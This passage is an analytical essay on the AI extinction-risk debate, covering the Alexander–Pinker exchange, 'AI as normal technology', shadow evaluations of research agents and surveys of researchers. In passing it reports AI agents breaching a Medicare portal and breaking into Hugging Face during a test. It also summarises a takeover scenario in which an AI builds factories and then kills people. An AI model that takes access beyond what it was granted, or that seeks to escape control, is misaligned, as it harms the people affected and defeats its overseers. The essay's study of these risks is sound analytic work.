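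Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's writing about AI was "dishonorable". On the argument about intelligence, he wrote that no deeper theory is needed to say that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that AI will at some point overtake people.

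He also listed times when Pinker had doubted that AI would improve. In a 2022 debate, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do that sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

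Pinker's long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), appeared on 23 November. It opens with the bleaker ending of AI 2027, a scenario Alexander helped write. In it, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and covers the prairies with factories, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. Pinker writes that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, and points out that this makes extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

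That summary omits that Alexander's one in five applies only to a world in which AI has already become too powerful for humans to stop. If the chance of reaching that world were 60%, for example, his overall estimate would be 12%. That would still be alarming, but it would no longer be so far above the Rubio figure.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written in Rand's voice, observes that Alexander and Pinker agree about more than they admit. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it. Their remaining disagreements are partly about facts and partly about who has to prove what.

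The main factual dispute is whether intelligence is general enough to keep rising past the human level. Alexander cites studies in which people, rats, primates and birds that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He says the same is true of AI, since the models that translate best are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training. This is good evidence that progress in AI is broad, but weaker evidence that intelligence is one thing, because each new generation of models gets more data and computing power for everything at once. GPT-5 was excellent at mathematics but had no long-term memory storage, a combination that would be very strange in a human and that fits Pinker's description well.

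Pinker is also right that thinking cannot replace experiments. No amount of intelligence would reveal the side effects of a new drug without data from living things. But an AI can read the results of other people's experiments and design new ones for people or robots to carry out. The need for observation could slow AI down a great deal without keeping it below the human level. Pinker says his opponents assume AI would be omniscient, but Alexander's argument does not require this.

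Pinker and Alexander also disagree about whether AI's dependence on people makes a catastrophe less likely. According to Robbins, Pinker regards AI's need for chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, because people make both. Alexander expects that people will themselves hand over the power. Dependence does protect people today, since an AI that killed the people who run power stations would soon lose its electricity. That protection would end if robots could run the power stations and chip factories, which is why the factories come before the killing in AI 2027. Anyone can watch for this change, so Pinker and Alexander could at least make the kind of bet Pinker prefers on whether it happens.

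They disagree more deeply about who bears the burden of proof. Alexander accepts that AI progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling argument for any particular ceiling, including one just below human ability. He therefore thinks that anyone who predicts such a ceiling should justify it. Pinker thinks that people who predict the end of the world need to offer much more than a trend and a story. Robbins quotes him calling stated probabilities of unprecedented disasters "moods with decimal points". Pinker has long argued that because nobody can replay history thousands of times, such figures express little more than the speaker's confidence.

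The phrase is fair to many estimates of p(doom). Alexander's own estimates have varied, and he has no record of predicting extinctions to judge them by. But "preposterous" is also an estimate, though a vaguer one, and Pinker has no such record either. Alexander's point about ceilings supports taking seriously the possibility that AI will surpass human ability, if we have no reason to expect a ceiling below that level. It does not establish how far AI will go or whether it will be hostile.

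An older objection of Pinker's is harder to dismiss. In a passage that the economist Tyler Cowen quoted in his Marginal Revolution post *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that people who fear AI build a chain of abstract reasoning by adding "one dubious assumption after another". Long chains do weaken quickly. If an argument needs four premises and each has a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of 0.5^4, or about 6%. At 80% each, it is 41%, and at 20% each, it is less than 0.2%. The result depends heavily on how likely each premise is, so to show that the probability is negligible, Pinker would need numerical estimates of the kind he distrusts.

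### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

Lennard and Ball object to having that argument at all. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writes that whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds it suspicious that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms.

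In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* argued that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, describes the editorial as one of several attempts to dismiss the subject or treat it as a concern for the distant future.

The distraction argument assumes that attention is limited, so that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about other things. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or emphasised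 its benefits, and then reported how concerned they were about different dangers.

The participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as bias in AI systems, than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so they would probably have detected a large effect.

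This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that readers who learn about extinction risk stop caring about bias. But people answering a survey can worry about both without giving anything up, whereas parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, says the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also describes an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

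There is less evidence about institutions, and most of it goes against the distraction argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen as discussion of existential risk has grown, and in some cases has risen. The British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 concentrated on existential risk, but the analysis compares this to a climate summit that concentrates on warming rather than air pollution. This evidence can't rule out that concern about immediate harms such as bias would have grown faster if newspapers had never mentioned extinction.

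After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal in September, Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse. If a company neglects ordinary security because its managers are thinking about superintelligence, that is a real problem. But a breach like this is both a present harm to patients and the kind of failure that people who fear a loss of control want developers to prevent. Better isolation and monitoring of agents would help with both concerns.

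The overlap is smaller for other harms. Testing whether a model can design a virus does not help a town whose water a data centre is using, or an artist whose work a company copied. Money spent on such tests is not available for addressing these harms, and Lennard's warning is most plausible here. Finding out whether this has happened would take a study of budgets and legislation.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

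In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026), published in Prospect in October, Ball objects to the source of the claims about AI catastrophe. He is dismayed that journalists who covered Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic hardly asked where those claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology know best. Ball thinks the companies have exploited old stories about thinking machines and the public's deference to experts, creating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He says they also describe progress in AI as though it were a law of nature. He writes that the proper answer to them concerns "the framing" and not the probabilities.

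He is right that no law of nature compels companies to build AI. If executives believe that their product might kill everyone, they could stop, and an interviewer should ask why they haven't. But the claim that AI could escape human control may be true even if newspapers frame it badly. Testing that claim requires studying what AI does, as well as how newspapers discuss it.

Sceptics offer two commercial explanations for the warnings. One is that saying AI could end the world helps sell it by making it sound powerful. The other, Andreessen's bootlegger theory, is that executives want regulation to keep out competitors. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers both with evidence about who gave the warnings and when.

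Amodei discussed the danger from AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. He therefore cannot have invented these worries to sell Claude. They could still be useful to him now, and people can find it easier to hold a sincere belief when they also profit from it.

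The best test is what people say when they have nothing to gain. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has never worked for one of the leading AI companies and has campaigned about the danger since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year to speak more freely, and Ball accepts that nobody can call him a mere foot soldier. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. LeCun, who shared the 2018 award with Bengio and Hinton, says he is not worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

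This evidence refutes the claim that the companies made up the danger, but it does not show that the danger is real. The witnesses are also not all independent. Kokotajlo and several others who left belong to the same small community of safety researchers as many of the people who stayed. Bengio and Hinton came to the subject from mainstream research, late in their careers, so their opinions are stronger evidence. The idea that fear is good for sales also fits badly with the fall in AI shares during the September warnings, which Lennard herself notes.

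None of this fully answers her, because her argument does not depend on what the executives believe or why. Even a sincere warning can draw attention away from other subjects. The evidence that this happens is weak, but she is right that an executive's fear of extinction does not excuse neglecting the harm his company is doing now.

### Dismissal in politics

Business interests also influence some of the people who dismiss the danger. After Coxon resigned, many posts accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, and some said it was for the largest AI companies. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were themselves promoting much of this message, and that it had gained influence in the White House. He concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the opposite message. AI companies do not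 all want the same laws, so there are financial motives on both sides.

On 14 September, the day Lennard's article appeared, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press report "Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'..." (September 2026). The word implies deliberate deception. This is the least defensible of the dismissals, because the record of Amodei, Hinton and Bengio shows that the leading people giving the warnings believe them.

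Trump soon softened his tone. On 4 October he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, "Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...", October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, "Trump says AI risks can be managed...", November 2026).

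Trump's policy has changed less than his language. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in "Trump warns against robust regulations..." (November 2026). Someone could hold this position on regulation while believing that the danger is real.

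## The view that AI is a normal technology with slow effects

Some sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly and question only how soon, and how drastically, it will change the world. The best known are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, who set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society but took decades to do so. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in July 2026, Narayanan said "We're not AI skeptics" and described AI as a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution.

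### From a better model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, new habits and differently organised companies. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example from software in which language models came first, then code editors built on them, then people who use those editors to make simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in methods may not speed up the later stages.

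Turning a method into a product takes longest where mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to beat every human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. That loop took more than two decades, because developers could not safely let cars with poor software learn by crashing.

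Another of their examples is a tool that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a clue that is no help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the problem.

AI adoption is slower than headlines suggest because people can try a tool without relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The distinction between trying AI and relying on it still matters, though these figures are now old.

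Institutions adapt even more slowly. Electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from installing electric power until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more autonomy.

Software is the hardest case for this account to explain. By May 2026, three years after the first Claude model came out, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. Programmers could change quickly because they build their own tools, can test most of their work easily and can undo their mistakes. Hospitals can do much less of this, so electrification is probably a better guide to medicine than to programming. That difference is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor because any self-reinforcing acceleration would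 begin in AI research, which has more in common with programming than with medicine.

### Why AGI would not be a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. It was obvious to the Manhattan Project's scientists that their bomb worked, and it changed the war almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. They say a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to do anything differently.

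They also find fault with each of the usual definitions of AGI. OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world more than it describes a machine. Whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it experiment on patients, and no laboratory test can determine that. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which is hard to observe from outside. The most common definitions rely on benchmarks, but developers can build systems that score well on a benchmark and aren't very useful.

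OpenAI's threshold would also move as AI approached it. When a machine takes over a task, the price of that task usually falls and people shift to work that machines cannot yet do. Suppose AI takes over tasks that make up 60% of the value of all work and cuts their price by 95%. If people keep buying the same amount of everything, those tasks fall in value from 60 to 3, while the rest are still worth 40. AI would then be doing 3/43, or about 7%, of the work by value, so a system that did "most economically valuable work" at the old prices would fall far short of that at the new ones.

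Narayanan and Kapoor make a convincing case against organising plans around the day when somebody announces AGI, but a process without milestones can still be fast. METR's time horizon has no special threshold, yet at the current rate it grows about tenfold a year. The argument for gradual effects therefore has to rely on the later stages being slow.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about danger. They distinguish a system's capability, or how well it does specified tasks, from its power, or its ability to change its surroundings. Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two. Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments also require somebody to give the system access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising but think people can still choose to withhold power.

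They expect companies to make that choice mainly because badly controlled AI is bad for business. Waymo, which introduced its self-driving cars cautiously, became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They want regulators to penalise carelessness where the market does not.

They also deny that AI will leave people far behind, because people can use AI too. They consider chess an exception because speed of calculation matters so much in it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Tests in which people had little to lose, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity, would not settle the prediction about persuasion.

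The distinction between capability and power is useful, but a capable system can sometimes obtain access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better isolation would have stopped the agents. That would show that people can keep control, but they might still fail to do so. The example of self-driving cars is also unusually favourable, because crashes are easy to see and the company responsible loses customers. A subtle fault in a model that a company uses only for its own research might go unnoticed for a long time.

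### Self-improvement as a possible exception

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more guarded about recursive self-improvement. In the original essay, they noted that AI development already relied heavily on AI, and thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a sudden jump. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system and an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

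By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement. He said that people should take that possibility seriously, though he was not particularly worried about it. He also argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everybody out of work.

This is a change of emphasis more than a retreat, since he and Kapoor had admitted in the AI Snake Oil essay that they could be wrong about self-improvement and had called for early warning systems. But the new wording matters, because if the framework holds only until AI research becomes self-accelerating, it cannot reassure somebody who expects that in 2028.

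In November the two helped found a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. But the first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They suspect that AI is improving much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

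### The shadow evaluations

Their main evidence for this suspicion comes from an experiment published in August. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central question of a machine-learning paper that was not yet public and asked the researchers who wrote it to grade the result. In this design, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

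They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other called for a way to detect when the nature of the data fed to an AI model for tables has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments and full access to the web. The authors gave the personas paper 2, a rejection, and the other 1, a strong rejection, on a scale from 1 to 6.

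The agents were good engineers. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents lacked judgement. The personas agent set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five. The other agent tried a handful of signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". An AI reviewer built into the system never accepted a draft in 15 rounds, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They were honest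 enough to drop their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them.

The experiment had only five runs: two pilots, the two main runs, and a repeat of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. Before the experiment, collaborators had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true success rate, two papers would both fail 49% of the time (0.7²). The two rejections are therefore weak evidence of how often agents succeed. The records of how the agents failed are more informative, because the same mistakes recurred with a different model and different software.

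The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. They published the reviews, along with logs for the paper that has since become public, so that others could check their interpretation. Bias probably does not explain scores this low. A bigger limitation is that AI has advanced since the study. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had restricted the model's ability to do frontier AI research, and GPT-6 Astra came out a few weeks later.

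A second test, by the research group Epoch AI, measured results directly rather than relying on anyone's opinion of a paper. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This test also covered only one discovery.

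OpenAI's own figures are more mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. But they fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), so they have not mastered all of the engineering either.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that faster AI progress may not require the skills they tested. Developers might make a lot of progress by having agents improve one well-defined measure after another while people choose the measures. METR's finding that AI is probably already speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests this can work, at least for a while. The shadow evaluations are evidence against full automation of research in mid-2026, but not against a large acceleration with people still in charge.

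### Whether automated research could remove the bottlenecks

People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI could do much of the work of removing the bottlenecks. Automated researchers could make models more reliable, and automated engineers could adapt them to each company's software. New companies could organise themselves around AI from the start, as new factories did around electricity, without waiting for older firms to change. Anthropic warns that AI able to design its own successor could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for, though it does not consider this inevitable.

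The disagreement is mainly about whether AI can speed up the adoption of new technology, which depends on people. Faster research matters much less, as a simple example shows. Suppose an advance takes one year to invent, four to become a product and 20 to spread through the economy, for a total of 25 years. If AI makes the first two stages ten times faster, the total falls only to 20.5 years. If it also makes the last stage four times faster, the total falls to 5.5. These numbers are invented, and real stages overlap.

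AI can probably shorten some of these delays. Kapoor and colleagues consider the claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and the usual objection that clinical trials take years. They say the analysis should start with that objection, and ask whether computer simulations and reformed regulators could make drug testing faster. This is sensible, but it makes the length of the delay depend on choices that people have not yet made. Some waiting is harder to avoid, because somebody has to take a drug for five years to find out whether it causes harm after five years, unless a simulation becomes good enough to replace the trial.

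The other reply is that AI might become dangerous before it is widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing a test, and a company that automates its research will use its most capable models internally before it sells them. Narayanan and Kapoor could call this a form of deployment and ask for controls inside the company as well. Their principle would then still hold, but the decades that society needs to adopt AI would no longer offer much protection against this risk.

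A critic writing as oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks that the normal-technology essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that governing AI and giving it the right values are extremely urgent. The essay's popularity is not evidence against it. The urgency is justified if AI research itself could lead to a loss of control, but it is a weaker objection to the essay's predictions about jobs and economic growth, where it matters a great deal that institutions change slowly.

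### Responsible scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams shares many of these doubts but is more interested in their limits. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective", which predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within a few years, that it will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards.

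Williams leans towards what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics doubt these predictions but acknowledge what AI can already do. They accept that machines could in principle do anything the human mind does, and they do not dismiss language models as fancy auto-complete or confidently announce that progress is about to stop. Williams's examples include Narayanan and Steven Pinker.

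His first reason for doubt is that the believers predict the largest and fastest transformation in history, and such predictions should start with a low probability. The probability is very low if the comparison is with past decades, because very few have seen a lasting jump in the rate of economic growth. It is higher if the comparison is with technologies as general as steam power, electricity, computers and the internet, because steam, at least, helped to cause such a jump. A low starting probability is a reason to ask for strong evidence, but it matters less as that evidence accumulates.

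Sceptics also doubt the individual predictions. Self-improvement may be slower than believers expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation of society more gradual. Williams knows of no conclusive argument for any of these doubts, so he thinks responsible sceptics must allow that the believers might be right. Even if the doubts are justified, they show only that believers are wrong about speed and scale. The best arguments for them do not dispute that AI is heading in the direction believers describe.

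This is a large concession, because a transformation that takes 30 years instead of three would still happen within the lifetimes of most people now alive. But the slower pace would give researchers time to learn from early failures and governments time to pass laws, so a sceptic who is right only about speed may also be right that the danger is smaller.

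## What AI researchers say in surveys

People who fear AI often cite a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Sceptics cite another in which only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Both figures are accurate, and they do not conflict, because the first is how likely the median researcher thinks such an outcome is, and the second is the share of researchers who worry about existential risk most.

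The 5% figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London. Field's survey is much smaller, but it also tested how much researchers know about AI safety.

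| Survey | When | Who answered | Share of those invited | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 15% | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 4.3% | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
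| Field | Published 2025 | 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students | About 10% | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |

O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from 4.3% of the 99,516 people they invited. The response rate they report, 7.6%, includes everyone who started the survey.

### The probability of extinction

AI Impacts asked each respondent one randomly chosen question out of three about extinction. The broadest was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median was also 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for a version that covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI.

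The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. For example, if five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks.

The median answer was 10% for extinction caused by losing control of AI, but 5% for extinction caused by AI in any way. This is odd, because the broader risk includes the narrower one and so must be at least as likely. The two groups' answers were closer than the medians suggest, with 51% of those asked the narrow question answering at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the broad one. Because people favour round numbers, that small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Still, the narrow question should have produced clearly lower answers, and it did not. The answers probably reflect respondents' general level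 of concern more than a calculation about the exact event in the question.

Respondents also imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

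Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. But 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

In the 2022 survey, researchers as a group gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047, but the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

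These answers are three years old. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published the results.

### The greatest worry

The London team invited people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, including some from other fields who study AI or use it in their work. It asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%), while existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

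Researchers can give a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes extinction even if none of them names extinction as their greatest worry. For example, 100 researchers might all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is certain to spread false information. They could all name misinformation as their greatest worry, and their median estimate for extinction would still be 5%.

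AI Impacts' respondents ranked the dangers in much the same way. Of 11 scenarios, the spread of false information concerned the most respondents, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals was not in the top five.

The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since one answer could belong to up to three categories. Some of the people who gave these answers may not have had a catastrophe in mind. Even combined, these worries were about half as common as worries about how people use AI, which appeared in nearly 25% of answers.

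O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The answers fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because someone who expected superintelligence by 2035 might still have worried most about fake news in 2024. The answers are also older than the paper, which came out in March 2026, almost a year after Tech Brew (2025) reported on the survey.

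Among the London researchers, 87% said that the benefits of AI outweighed or equalled the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. This optimism does not seem to come from ignoring the risks, since the largest group (41%) in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, saw both high risks and high benefits.

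Researchers give extreme dangers more prominence when asked about severity. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They put dangerous capabilities among the five risks most likely to cause the most severe harm in the next five years. This does not show that opinion has changed since the London survey, because the two groups answered different questions.

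### Whether AGI is coming

The London team also asked whether AGI is inevitable. Of its respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The result shows that outright disbelief in AGI is a minority position among AI researchers, but not how soon they expect it. The team gave no definition or date, so someone who expected AGI next year and someone who expected it in 300 years could both agree.

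In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people that sceptics often cite. In it, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Similarly, only 27% of respondents in Field's survey agreed that existing kinds of machine learning can produce it. These results are compatible with the London survey, because a researcher can think that AGI is inevitable but will need new methods.

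Some press coverage treated doubts about existing technology as doubts about AGI itself. eWeek reported that 76% of researchers considered AGI unrealistic with existing technology, then discussed what would follow if AGI were "an unrealistic goal as the AI researchers claim". Those researchers had doubted that existing technology would lead to AGI, and many may have expected another approach to succeed.

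Asked to choose between two goals, 77% of respondents to the AAAI survey preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. This is some evidence that most researchers do not want AGI to be the field's overriding aim. But the wording probably exaggerated the majority, because few people would reject an "acceptable" balance of risks and benefits.

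In the London survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more often enthusiastic about AI than afraid of it. They were much more likely than those who did not think it inevitable to want AI development to go as fast as possible. Only 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, though this was more than the 1% of other researchers who did. The other researchers worried more about hype (10% against 2%).

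### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field found that respondents fell into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The second group tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, and they knew more about AI safety research.

Instrumental convergence is central to the argument that AI is dangerous, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the term, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. The better people knew the concept, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

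There was a more striking difference between respondents who knew scalable oversight well and those who didn't. This field studies how to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 26 people knew it well, so the 15% is about four people.

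Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited from a fellowship programme in AI safety. They know the terminology and take the danger seriously, so they could account for much of the correlation between familiarity and concern.

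Field's survey included an experiment that partly tests whether unfamiliarity with the arguments explains low concern. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. The test was weak, since the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached that part of the survey. Still, if unfamiliarity were the main reason for low concern, a clear summary from Russell should have made more difference.

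The AI Impacts data also suggest that having thought about the subject has a modest effect on people's answers. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everybody else, though those who had thought about it most gave somewhat higher figures. In Field's survey, 29% of the people familiar with instrumental convergence still expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

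In Field's survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

### Insiders and safety specialists

The London team's results are weak evidence of opinion inside the companies that build the strongest models, because 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 AI researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at programming and research to themselves.

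Among the 25 people interviewed, the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, who can see unreleased models but also influence one another. Because the sample is so small, the interviews are better evidence of what leading researchers worry about than of how many share the worry.

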